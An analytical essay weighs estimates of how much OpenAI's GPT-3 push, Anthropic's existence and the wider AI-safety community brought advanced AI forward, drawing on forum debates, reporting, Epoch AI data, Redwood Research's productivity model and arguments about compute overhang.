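Suppose a company releases a model in January and an open model matches it in July. The six-month lag measures how long the company kept its advantage. It helps estimate how much the company can charge, or how long it could pause before rivals caught up, but it is almost no guide to what would have happened without the company. The open model's makers would then have had no answers from the company's model to train on and no proof that such a model was possible, so their model might have arrived years after July.

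### From GPT-3's lead to a speed-up

GPT-3's lead came from OpenAI as a whole, only part of which was motivated by safety. Hao describes Amodei as the person who insisted on using all 10,000 chips at once, against colleagues who favoured a more gradual increase. Powerful colleagues supported him for other reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in large transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to try the most ambitious option available. Alec Radford, who had started the GPT series, was not a safety researcher either. Without Amodei's group, OpenAI might well have built a smaller model in 2020 and reached GPT-3's size some months later, still ahead of everyone else.

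Christiano's "few days" leaves out most of this. He did not co-write the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and colleagues thank him only for discussions and comments on drafts.

Habryka came closer to an estimate for GPT-3 in the exchange about ChatGPT. He guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made a bigger difference to total AI investment than the step from GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, to ChatGPT. He did not convert this into weeks, but he put ChatGPT's effect at 8 to 16 weeks. By his reasoning, GPT-3's effect should be at least as large, and perhaps larger, because any given sum was a bigger share of AI investment in 2020 than in 2023. An effect of 8 to 16 weeks is 13% to 26% of a 14-month lead, so it would not require most of the lead to last until AGI arrives.

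The result depends heavily on what fraction of the lead safety-motivated people were responsible for and what fraction of that survives. If they were responsible for half of the 14 months and a quarter of that survives, AGI comes about eight weeks sooner. If they were responsible for a quarter and a tenth of that survives, it comes 11 days sooner. If they were responsible for all of it and half survives, it comes seven months sooner. All of these fractions are invented, and neither the dates of rival models nor the compute trend can narrow them down.

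## Estimates for Anthropic's existence

Critics also say that Anthropic itself sped AI up, beyond what its founders had done at OpenAI. Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, listed a "successful, careful AI lab" among four kinds of project that could make a catastrophe less likely. He argued that such a company could fund alignment research and set practices for others to copy, and that it need not speed AI up much if it released nothing more advanced than its rivals already had. A commenter disagreed, guessing that Anthropic's existence had shortened AI timelines by 3 to 5 months in the previous nine months alone.

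Karnofsky has a personal stake in the question. He disclosed in the post that his wife was Anthropic's co-founder and president and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic himself, as Wiblin noted when introducing a July 2025 interview with him. But most of his arguments about the 3 to 5 months concern how technology spreads, and readers can check those without trusting him.

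### Three to five months in nine

The critic thought that OpenAI had almost no competition in early 2023, since Google had not yet deployed anything serious. Without Anthropic, in the critic's view, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT, and then with a plain GPT-4 that had no plugins or tool for running code. Instead, OpenAI had to respond to everything Anthropic did, such as letting its chatbot, Claude, read 100,000 tokens at once. Most of the critic's estimate of 3 to 5 months came from the belief that Anthropic had caused OpenAI to release both ChatGPT and GPT-4 early.

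If the field made nine months of progress and would have made only four to six without Anthropic, the company was responsible for between a third and just over half of all AI progress in that time, which is hard to believe of a young company with one chatbot. It is much easier to accept that Anthropic brought two products forward by 3 to 5 months. Karnofsky based his reply on this distinction. He called it "a big leap" from a product arriving some months early to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arriving the same number of months early.

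The critic replied that the product dates, if anything, gave a lower bound, because an early release brings in money, talent and demand for chips sooner, and better AI then helps to build the next AI, so three months could grow into more. Karnofsky didn't see how it could. He argued that releases and demonstrations that excite investors were nearly certain to happen at some point before transformative AI. Moving all of them three months earlier would therefore bring transformative AI forward by three months at most, provided there was enough time for them to matter either way.

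He also gave reasons to expect less than three months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back and released GPT-4 on the same date, research would have continued in the meantime. The most important companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed for those few months, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out.

The rest depends on how investors behave. If investment starts with the first sensational product and builds over time from there, an early ChatGPT brings the whole boom forward. If investment depends instead on how capable the best visible AI is, GPT-4 would have drawn the same amount anyway, much as Christiano thought. Karnofsky guessed that the truth lay between the two.

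His position can be turned into a rough sum. Suppose ChatGPT came three months early, half of the money and talent it attracted followed the calendar, and the newcomers account for 30% of progress from then until AGI. The speed-up is

3 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 months,

or about two weeks. Both fractions are invented, but the result falls inside the 1 to 4 weeks that Christiano guessed for ChatGPT's release as a whole. To get the critic's full three months, both fractions have to be 1, which means that investors ignore what the models can do and that the established companies contribute nothing.

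Karnofsky noted that ChatGPT also made policymakers pay attention sooner, and he thought regulation might depend more on calendar time than research does. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down should therefore lower their estimate of how far AI was brought forward, though he didn't say by how much. The critic expected Anthropic in particular to have the opposite effect, because a company that has to attract investors can't say too loudly that everyone should slow down, and so ends up opposing any rule that would seriously slow AI. Karnofsky found this far from obvious, since big companies have often supported rules that slow their whole industry.

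### Why OpenAI released ChatGPT when it did

Journalists have partly confirmed the critic's account of OpenAI's motives. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, with chatbots for trying it. In mid-November 2022, its executives instead told staff to release a chatbot quickly using an older model. Some of them feared that rivals would upstage the company before GPT-4 was ready, and they also hoped to collect feedback that would improve GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel named Anthropic as the rival in The Atlantic in November 2023. They reported that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders told employees to launch their own within weeks.

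Both stories rely on unnamed insiders, but they agree with each other and make it likely that Anthropic hastened ChatGPT's release. They also imply that it did so by no more than about three and a half months, because OpenAI had planned to release a chatbot alongside GPT-4, which came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. That is towards the lower end of the critic's range, and it is a change only in a product's release date.

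The reporting doesn't support the other half of the claim, that GPT-4 itself came early. Before the scare in November, OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4 in early 2023, and the mid-March release was no earlier than that. OpenAI had also shared a version of the model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, so a decision in November couldn't have sped up its main training. Anthropic had existed since 2021 and might have made OpenAI hurry earlier, but neither story describes that.

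A forum post about a later Anthropic model, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative*, suggests a useful test for claims of this kind, which is to ask what a lab cut to release a model sooner. If competition makes OpenAI release its next model three months early, OpenAI has to shorten some stage of the work, such as the main training run or the fine-tuning after it. Cutting the training run short gives the public a weaker model sooner but hardly advances the frontier. Cutting safety tests gets the same model out sooner, which is worrying in itself but doesn't make the next model any easier to build. With ChatGPT, OpenAI saved the time by using a model it already had.

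OpenAI might also have rushed without Anthropic. DeepMind and Google already had their own chatbots, and Roose's sources spoke of rivals in the plural. If there was a 50% chance that someone else would have set off the same rush, Anthropic's expected effect on ChatGPT's release date falls from 15 weeks to seven and a half. Applying the same two invented fractions gives a speed-up of about eight days.

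### Claude's delayed release

Anthropic could have started the AI boom itself. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. It announced Claude on 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out.

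How much credit Anthropic deserves for delaying Claude depends on the comparison. If it had launched Claude at the start of June 2022 and the public had reacted as it did to ChatGPT, the boom would have begun six months sooner, so holding Claude back avoided a large change in dates. But a world without Anthropic would have had neither Claude nor rumours about it. Compared with that world, holding Claude back can reduce the speed-up Anthropic caused to nearly zero, but can't make it negative.

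One forum commenter ranked what a company can do by how much it speeds up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, demonstrating it, and releasing it to customers. Claude in 2022 seems to have been the third case. If Hao and Warzel's sources are right, OpenAI hurried to launch before Anthropic, which was in no hurry to launch, and Anthropic would have had to keep Claude more secret for its delay to avoid speeding up the field.

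Many people outside the company came to believe this restraint was a policy. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, named after the 2024 model, reports that Dario Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a funder of AI-safety work, the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". It also quotes an Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who said the company wanted to avoid "making things worse". The post acknowledges that none of this was a hard public commitment.

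For a while, Anthropic's behaviour matched the impression that it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Claude 2 could read longer documents than its competitors but was otherwise clearly weaker than GPT-4. After Claude 3 came out in March 2024, someone asked the company whether it had such a policy, and reported that it said no and that it believed Claude 3 was noticeably ahead at release. Anthropic's published safety policy bases release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what other companies have released.

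Anthropic's willingness to lead weakens Karnofsky's 2023 argument more than anything the critic said. Karnofsky had expected the speed-up to be small if the company's releases stayed behind its rivals', and he thought it could make big profits that way. Once Anthropic was willing to release more advanced models than its rivals, estimates of its effect also had to include how far ahead it was.

### A lead of about three weeks

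Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, which makes it possible to convert a lead into time. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, led the index by about 0.8 points, so

lead time = 0.8 / 14 = 0.057 years,

or 21 days. That is how long the field, moving at its usual pace, would have needed to cover the gap. The margin is thin enough for measurement error to matter. Epoch's score for OpenAI's o1 differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables, which is equivalent to ten days. By September OpenAI had the top score again, with GPT-6 Astra.

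Three weeks is also much shorter than the lead of several months that Karnofsky hoped a careful company might one day use to have AI systems do a great deal of alignment research. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, a commenter whom others address as Ryan estimated Anthropic's lead when it matters at "median -3 months", meaning that the company would be three months behind.

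A company's effect on when AGI arrives doesn't depend only on its lead, because a company three months behind can still make its rivals move faster. Anthropic had no public product when it apparently frightened OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. A company may speed up its rivals more when it is close behind them than when it is slightly ahead. If competition from Anthropic made everyone else move 2% faster for three years, they would gain 22 days, which is as long as Fable 5's entire lead.

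The LessWrong post that judged Anthropic to shorten timelines "at least a little" based this mainly on this kind of pressure. It argued that few companies are really at the frontier, so one more makes the others more willing to cut corners, even if they care only about ordinary bugs and not about catastrophe. Its author didn't think Anthropic had leaked much technical knowledge, and noted that the company revealed little about reasoning models before OpenAI and DeepSeek did. He or she was more worried that Anthropic's open pursuit of self-improving AI would persuade other companies and governments to race for AGI in earnest, as adversaries. Such a race could make the arrival of AGI more dangerous without making it earlier, and an estimate in months would not measure that danger.

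Karnofsky thought the pressure had weakened with time. In mid-2022 he had taken a much more negative view of starting a careful AI company, because he feared the acceleration the critic described. He thought that after ChatGPT companies were racing anyway, so one more competitor added less pressure. He remained ambivalent, but by his reasoning a critic could be right about Anthropic's founding even if the same criticism was wrong about its present work.

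Anthropic adds less to the field than its models suggest, to the extent that its staff would otherwise be building AI elsewhere. But *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier, and wouldn't do such work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Those people add to the field's total effort. If 50 of them joined a field with an effective size of 5,000, they would account for 1% of its effort, or nearly four days of progress a year. Samin concludes that Anthropic's participation brings disaster sooner and makes it more likely, but doesn't estimate how much sooner.

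Investment raises the same difficulty, because some of the money Anthropic raised would have gone to its rivals. One of its early investors has rejected the suggestion that AI would come much more slowly without his money, though he accepted that people worried about AI have reason to object to his investing in it. But a second company with fast-growing sales may convince investors that the first one's success was not a fluke, which would increase total investment. The index can't distinguish these cases or show how much the runner-up had learned from Anthropic's earlier products.

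Anthropic's staff do not appear to have published their own estimate of how many months the company's existence brought advanced AI forward. The estimate of 3 to 5 months remains the only one with any stated reasoning. A harsher critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that founding a "safety-first" competitor shortened timelines so much that nothing else its founders did could make up for it, but gave no number.

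### AI-assisted research in 2026

If Claude makes Anthropic's own researchers faster, it could speed up AI without help from competition or investors. Anthropic has published several measures of this. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced earlier in the year, cited a staff survey that seemed to show a fourfold gain in productivity.

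Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, doubted the last figure and complained in a post that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey or what it meant by productivity. One natural meaning of a fourfold gain is that the company would be equally happy if it lost AI assistance but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. On that definition, Redwood's best guess was about 1.55 times. Other definitions give bigger numbers for the same situation. For example, an employee might need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but would never have taken on many of them without it. A reader of the post pointed out that AI changes what work a company does as well as how fast it does it. The share of code that Claude writes is even harder to interpret, and Redwood considered an AI that does 90% of the work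 far less useful than staff who work ten times faster.

Faster staff also don't make AI progress faster by the same factor, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Redwood's model attributes two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs. If staff work X times faster and computing power for experiments stays the same, then

pace of progress = (2/3) × Xᵃ + 1/3,

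where a measures how much research depends on labour. The post's best guess for a was 0.55, but it considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Dependence on labour (a) | Pace if staff are 1.55 times faster | Pace if staff are 4 times faster | Staff speed needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 times |

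The last column matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a sign of dramatic acceleration. The company estimated that this would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In its post, Redwood was very sceptical of this estimate because its own model requires only a little over fivefold. If computing power is the main constraint, the model requires a 21-fold gain, as the first row shows, which is still well below Anthropic's estimate. The survey may have measured something looser than staff speed, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

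All of these numbers compare Anthropic with a hypothetical Anthropic whose staff have no AI assistance. Measuring the effect of the company's existence requires comparing the actual world with one in which the same researchers work elsewhere and use another company's AI. Redwood's guess of 1.55 gives a pace of 1.18, which over a year puts Anthropic 66 days ahead of where it would be with no AI assistance. If, for illustration, the best alternative tool would have made the same people 1.45 times faster, their pace would have been 1.15, and the difference over a year would be only 11 days. If Anthropic contributes a quarter of the field's progress, its 11-day gain moves the whole field forward by less than three days.

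The effect could be larger than that, because Anthropic sells Claude to outside programmers and scientists, some of whom work on AI. It would also be larger if Anthropic were the first to fully automate its research, since overall AI progress might then depend largely on progress inside one company. Nobody has published an estimate for either possibility.

In Redwood's post, the forecast was that AI would automate coding in about four years, and that a confirmed fourfold gain would shorten this to about 1.3 years. Almost all of that 2.7-year change would come from Anthropic revealing that AI was already more capable than expected, and only a small part from anyone having brought the milestone forward.

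## Estimates for the whole safety community, and whether an early start brings an early finish

Habryka traced the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and, last, Anthropic to the safety community. He wrote in early 2023 that the community had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", and that he would feel better about a world where none of the three companies existed. He gave no figure for the effect, so readers asked for one in the comments under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

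### Five years, a decade or forty

One reader remembered a conversation in which Habryka had seemed to mean a speedup of more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months. The reader put the question to Habryka, who evidently replied that a decade in expectation "seems quite extreme". He gave about a 3% chance that people close to the rationality community had sped AI up by more than ten years.

Another commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", put the speed-up at around five years in expectation and gave no reasoning. Someone who had helped revive LessWrong after its quietest years was surprised, having thought people believed the figure was 10 to 40 years. That range is one person's impression of what others thought, so it isn't really an estimate. The same person wouldn't have given up LessWrong's whole history for five more years, because they thought that without it people would have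 put perhaps a hundredth as much direct effort into the alignment problem. Somebody replied that they saw no argument for a speed-up of more than five years unless chips stopped improving, since today's methods would otherwise become cheap enough for someone to try within a decade.

An expected speed-up of five years is consistent with a 3% chance of more than ten only if the typical speed-up is large. Suppose the cases above ten years average 15. They add 0.03 × 15, or 0.45 years, to the expected speed-up, so most of the five years must come from the other 97% of cases, which have to average about 4.7 years.

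A forty-year speed-up is much harder to defend. If the Metaculus date of October 2032 is right, it would mean that without the safety community, advanced AI would not have arrived until 2072, with nobody making a serious attempt to build it even as chips kept getting cheaper.

### From safety ideas to three companies

The reader who asked Habryka for a number also tried to reconstruct his reasoning. In this reconstruction, people who take AGI seriously help start companies such as DeepMind earlier than anyone else would have. Those companies openly aim at AGI instead of narrow products, which makes it respectable to spend millions of dollars training a general model. Their demand then leads to better methods and chips sooner.

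The history of DeepMind supports the first step fairly well. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence before he founded the company in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Cade Metz of the New York Times has reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong and did more than almost anyone to spread the idea of AI risk, introduced Legg and Hassabis to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, who became a leading funder of safety research, also invested early. But Legg had worked around 2000 for a start-up that hoped to build general AI, and Hassabis had designed computer games and then studied neuroscience with AI in mind. Both would probably have tried to build AGI anyway, though it is less clear that anyone would have funded them in 2010.

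The safety community contributed more to OpenAI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, before they helped found the company in December 2015. In an email to Musk that May, which later came out in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. So the community gave OpenAI's founders their fear of AI and, through DeepMind, much of what they feared. In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, which is a reason to discount "more than anyone else", but he was well placed to know why he had started the company.

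Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, and Tallinn led their first round of funding in 2021. If DeepMind hadn't found investors in 2010, Google might not have bought it, and OpenAI might not have been founded to compete with it. In that case, Anthropic's founders would have had no OpenAI to leave. Any estimate for the whole community therefore depends a good deal on how soon somebody else would have funded a company like DeepMind.

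The next step, that these companies brought progress forward, is weaker, because other groups made progress without needing a safety-minded company. Google started a large neural-network project, Google Brain, in 2011. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, when they won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming chips. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017.

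A commenter in the 2023 thread listed seven people who would have worked on AI even without LessWrong: Sutskever, Hinton, Hassabis, Alex Graves, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. All seven were working on AI or something close to it before LessWrong opened in 2009, so the commenter is right, but this is evidence only that the field would have existed. Without LessWrong, Sutskever might have stayed at Google, whose leaders, by Karen Hao's account, were reluctant to train one giant model.

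The companies most clearly brought forward the decision to spend heavily on larger models. Judging by rival models and compute trends, GPT-3 came about 6 to 20 months early. An estimate of five years is right only if Google, Microsoft and Nvidia would have stopped at the modest language models they had already built, or if investors would have stayed away for years longer. Neither is impossible, and Hao's reporting on Google makes the first somewhat more likely than it would otherwise seem.

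None of these estimates subtracts the people whom the same ideas kept out of capabilities work. In another thread, a machine-learning expert described deciding about ten years earlier to work on safety rather than advance capabilities. The expert had several good ideas years before the field did, but might have carried them out badly. The reader who questioned Habryka had been doing "somewhat fringe AI stuff" for fun before moving to safety research, and thought they would almost certainly have noticed that larger models were worth trying if the community had not existed. Some such people might have founded a fourth company, though a few of them would not cancel the effect of the three that were founded.

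### If the three companies stopped now

A later claim sounds like an estimate of the same thing. In a discussion of whether Anthropic should unilaterally stop building AI, a commenter thought it plausible that AGI would come 5 to 10 years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped and nobody else did. The commenter saw no strong evidence that anyone else was pursuing AGI nearly as effectively, and thought the others were pretending, following the three companies' lead or stuck in a dead end. As an example, the commenter said that plenty of researchers had been toying with reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, but others put major resources into it only after OpenAI released o1.

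The estimate of 5 to 10 years is for the delay if the three companies stopped now, so it doesn't measure the safety community's past influence. After a stop, everyone else would keep what the companies have published, along with the knowledge that large language models work and that investors will pay for them. A world that had never had a safety community might lack some of that, and could be further behind. But a stop would also idle thousands of skilled people, most of whom would have been working on AI somewhere if the community had never existed, and this makes the delay from a stop longer. The community's past effect could therefore be more or less than 5 to 10 years.

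People had argued over a stronger version of the claim in December 2023, when someone suggested that without the three companies, businesses might take "a few decades more" to reach AGI. A critic compared this to the myth of the lone inventor, saying that other people were also working on the telephone and Alexander Graham Bell merely got to the patent office first. The critic thought the comparison suited AI especially well because the most impressive results had always needed the biggest computers available, so progress had come about as early as it could at a budget of roughly $1 billion a model.

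The claim's defender preferred a comparison with the Manhattan Project, arguing that a large, well-funded group can organise around something that ordinary development won't reach for years. Such a group needs talent, money and a leader with a far-fetched goal in the same place. The defender added that AGI was harder to take seriously than the atomic bomb, because physicists had equations showing that a bomb was possible.

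That seems to describe 2010 well, when AGI was an embarrassing topic and few investors would hear a pitch about it, but it fits the years since ChatGPT much less well. As others in the exchange said, rich people now believe in AGI, and if a laboratory closed, its staff could found new ones. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model only four months after OpenAI first showed o1, though it had OpenAI's example to follow.

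### How a late starter catches up

The reader who questioned Habryka granted, for the sake of argument, that the safety community had given AGI research a ten-year head start, but still expected a world without it to reach AGI less than 48 months after ours. The reason was overhang, the unused potential that builds up while nobody exploits it. Video games and other big industries would have kept paying for better chips, so in that world's 2023 people could still have bought a gaming card much like Nvidia's RTX 4090, perhaps with fewer of the circuits that suit neural networks. Each year more people could have afforded to try a larger model, until one of them persuaded an investor that the approach was promising. Progress from then on would have been an "absurdly shocking speedrun", because none of the easy improvements would have been made yet and the hardware to exploit them would already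 be on sale.

A small model with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose AGI needs 100 points of progress. Better chips supply 2 points a year regardless of who uses them, and the field's own work (its methods, skills and growing budgets) supplies 3. A field that starts in 2010 gains 5 points a year and reaches AGI in 2030.

If the field starts in 2020 instead, chips have already supplied 20 points by then, and 80 remain. At the same 5 points a year, those take 16 years, so AGI arrives in 2036, and starting ten years earlier brings it forward by six years. If the late starters also work a third faster than the early ones did, chips and researchers together supply 2 + 4 = 6 points a year, and the remaining 80 take 13.3 years. The early start then brings AGI forward by only 3.3 years. The table adds a case in which chips supply only 1 of the 5 points a year.

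| Pace of the late starters' own work | Speed-up if chips supply 2 points in 5 | Speed-up if chips supply 1 point in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the early starters' | 6 years | 8 years |
| A quarter faster | 3.9 years | 5 years |
| A third faster | 3.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Twice as fast | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero in both columns because a field that works twice as fast for ten years has done 20 years' work by 2030, and has the same chips.

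The right-hand column is probably nearer the truth. A commenter in the December 2023 thread reckoned that chips from around 2012 did about 16 times less work per dollar than those of the day, which comes to about a twelvefold gain in ten years. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, a company gets twelve times as much in

ln(12) / ln(3.3) = 2.1 years.

Cheaper chips would therefore have let someone who started ten years late make up about two of those years and finish about eight years late. Most of the growth in compute came from companies spending more, and spending doesn't accumulate during a delay.

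Whether the head start shrinks from eight years to less than four depends on how much faster the late starters work. There are decent reasons to think they would be faster. They could test an idea for a twelfth of the price, and a company that saw early success could raise its budget much more steeply than OpenAI dared to in 2018. The reader in the thread also thought that surprisingly little AI progress had come from insights that had to come in sequence. Most of it looked to them like random trial and error, or like network designs that had to wait for hardware. If each insight did depend on the last, the top row is the better estimate, and most of the head start remains.

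Late starters might also have had worse chips if demand from AI companies had helped to improve them. In the first column, the 3.3 years would rise to 4.2 if chips had improved only three quarters as fast until 2020. But AI accounted for only a small part of the demand for chips for most of that decade. Nvidia refused to give Hinton a chip when he asked for one in 2009, and it earned more from gaming than from data centres until the middle of 2020.

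The same reader thought the late world would care even less about safety, and that the community had gained "multiple leading labs who at least ostensibly consider the problem" in exchange for a few years of lost time. The reader couldn't say with much confidence that this was a bad deal.

### A year now for half a year later

Christiano made a related argument in a 2023 exchange with critics who considered overhang a dangerous excuse for speeding AI up. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring AGI forward by only half a year. His reasoning was that progress also depends on investment, chips, trained people and finished products. Better AI speeds up each of these, but by less than a year, because they take time of their own. He used the same ratio of one half for language-model agents, but here he applied it to AI progress generally.

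He then asked what the lost and regained time was worth. Suppose the field loses a year now, gets back a fraction r of a year later, and a later year is v times as useful for safety as a present one. The net change, in present years, is

r × v − 1,

which is zero when v = 1/r. With r at one half, the field breaks even if later years are worth twice as much. If only a quarter comes back, they have to be worth four times as much. AGI still arrives half a year early in Christiano's example, so breaking even means that the speed-up did no net harm to safety, not that there wasn't one.

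He expected v to be large because more people work on safety as the danger gets closer, and they have better systems to study. He also thought work done near the end would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the community's work so far. A factor of ten would more than make up for the loss even if the field got back only a fifth of a year. But that factor compares the last years with the early ones, and by 2023 safety work was already much more useful than it had been in the early years, so losing the same amount of time does more harm as AGI approaches.

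He guessed that faster progress did good on balance until sometime around GPT-3, and harm after that. He wrote that the world would probably be better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. It might then have reached the AI of early 2023 in 2018, and scaled up more slowly from there because it would already have used up the easy improvements and committed to bigger training runs. The ten-year head start would have shrunk to five years by 2018, and the world would have had eight years instead of three to get used to systems between GPT-3 and the models of 2023. He also thought it fairly likely that he would conclude in hindsight that even the progress of 2023 had done more good than harm, because useful safety research hadn't properly started until there were dangerous enough systems to study.

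So Christiano could accept that safety-minded people brought AGI forward by years and still deny that most of that acceleration did harm, since much of it came before 2020. The argument's history is a reason to be careful with it. A commenter in another thread recalled that fear of a hardware overhang was a common reason for pressing ahead at OpenAI in its early days. In hindsight the commenter thought the overhang effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed five years earlier. But the commenter thought other harms were larger, including that the safety community had less time to grow. Christiano's v has to include that growth too, because a year in which a field doubles in size is worth more than the papers written in it.

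His critics also saw a turning point, but put it slightly earlier, at GPT-2. They disagreed with him about what would have happened otherwise. They thought that building ever larger general language models wasn't inevitable, and that researchers could have ended up with smaller networks that each handled part of a problem, or with systems based on explicit rules. If so, starting later would not simply have meant building the same systems on better hardware, and the early start changed what kind of AI was built as well as when. The critics may be right that these alternatives were open in 2018, but they seem unlikely to have stayed open for long, because groups outside OpenAI were also finding scaling laws for language.

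Christiano also thought that some kinds of delay had especially little benefit. Having a model write out its reasoning before it answers is, like RLHF, fairly obvious and quick to develop, whereas a chip factory takes years to build. By this reasoning, starting early on a simple technique hardly brings advanced AI forward.

### Looking for overhang elsewhere

If overhang is a general feature of technology, it should show up in fields that stalled and then resumed. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) imagines a law that bans all progress in AI capabilities for five years and is then lifted. Chips improve during the ban, so developers can immediately train much bigger systems when it ends, and capabilities rise extremely fast for a while. Heninger looked for other technologies that had shown this kind of catch-up growth after an interruption and concluded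 that there were none.

That is the best evidence against a large overhang, and it counts against both the estimate of less than 48 months and fears about pauses. But a reader on the AI Impacts site, where Heninger's post appeared, pointed out that AI may be unusual. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops when the work stops, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which other industries keep making cheaper. If so, Heninger's other technologies would be a poor guide to AI.

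Another reader suggested warships, and claimed that countries had doubled the number in existence three times in about four years. Treaties had limited the building of large warships from 1922 until the end of 1936, while steelworks and shipyards went on improving. Someone, apparently Heninger, then found figures for the total tonnage of many countries' navies from 1865 to 2011. A comment under *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reported that these seemed to show overhang for the United States between the wars and perhaps for Italy, but not for any other great power. This is weak evidence for overhang, because the treaties also bound Britain and Japan, whose tonnage shows no such jump. The United States also had a world war to fight soon after the limits lapsed, so it would have built ships quickly anyway.

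In Christiano's exchange, a researcher offered further evidence from preliminary, unpublished work on advances in AI and other technologies. The researcher had compared two simple pictures. In one, each new system lands near a trend that depends only on the date, so a surprisingly good system has no lasting effect because the trend catches up with it. In the other, advances come at random and add up, with no trend to return to, so an early one leaves the field permanently ahead. In the data, a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, which fits the second picture and suggests that a head start lasts. The researcher warned that the data set was small and the statistics far from rigorous, but still guessed that Christiano was right. A third picture, in which the field draws its advances from a limited stock and has fewer left to find after each one, seemed closer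 to reality.

Much of the argument about overhang is about pauses, and people have often disagreed because they had different pauses in mind. One commenter thought that a halt to all AI research would leave only hardware improving, whereas a halt to only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem, because researchers would keep finding better methods with smaller models. A world without the safety community looks more like the second case, because universities and big companies would have carried on with translation, speech and image recognition, and only the giant general models would have been missing. This is a reason to expect a fast catch-up.

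Estimates of progress in the hardware itself vary widely. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* calculated that after a three-year pause, the same billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. The commenter assumed that the RTX 4090 was four times as good as its predecessor at running AI systems, and that three more such steps (4 × 4 × 4) would follow in three years. Nvidia released the next card, the 5090, in January 2025, 27 months after the 4090. At that pace, three years would bring one and a third steps, or about a sixfold gain even if each step were fourfold. The sixteenfold gain since 2012 implies only about a twofold gain in three years.

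The post that the commenter was answering argues that the things AI progress depends on all respond to demand, so a pause would slow them too. It also distinguishes the claim that a pause does harm because of overhang from the weaker claim that a pause helps less than it first appears to. People tend to confuse the two. The weaker claim is enough to justify a smaller estimate for the safety community, since a ten-year head start might bring advanced AI forward by only four years, though that would still be a speed-up.

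AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the choice in terms of a leading company that stops making bigger training runs and later resumes. It could catch up with the curve it would have been on, or it could carry on at the old rate and stay behind for good. The post places the truth "somewhere in the middle" without saying where. If the company makes up a share w of the lost ground, then

speed-up = (1 − w) × head start,

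so Christiano's half corresponds to w = 0.5, and turning ten years into less than four requires w to be above 0.6.

It raises the question of how much weaker a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been, and the answer would help settle w. If the model would have been nearly as good, then money and chips matter most, and a late starter with plenty of both catches up quickly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute a language model needs for a given result about every eight months. That is 7.5 halvings over the five years to GPT-4's release, so the 2018 run would have done about as well as one 180 times smaller in 2023. Their range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, gives a factor between about 20 and 4,000.

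A factor of 180 means that a late starter with 2023's chips and 2018's methods would have had a lot to discover. Those discoveries took the field five years. With cheaper experiments and bigger budgets, they might have taken two or three, but no historical case is close enough to AI for us to tell which.
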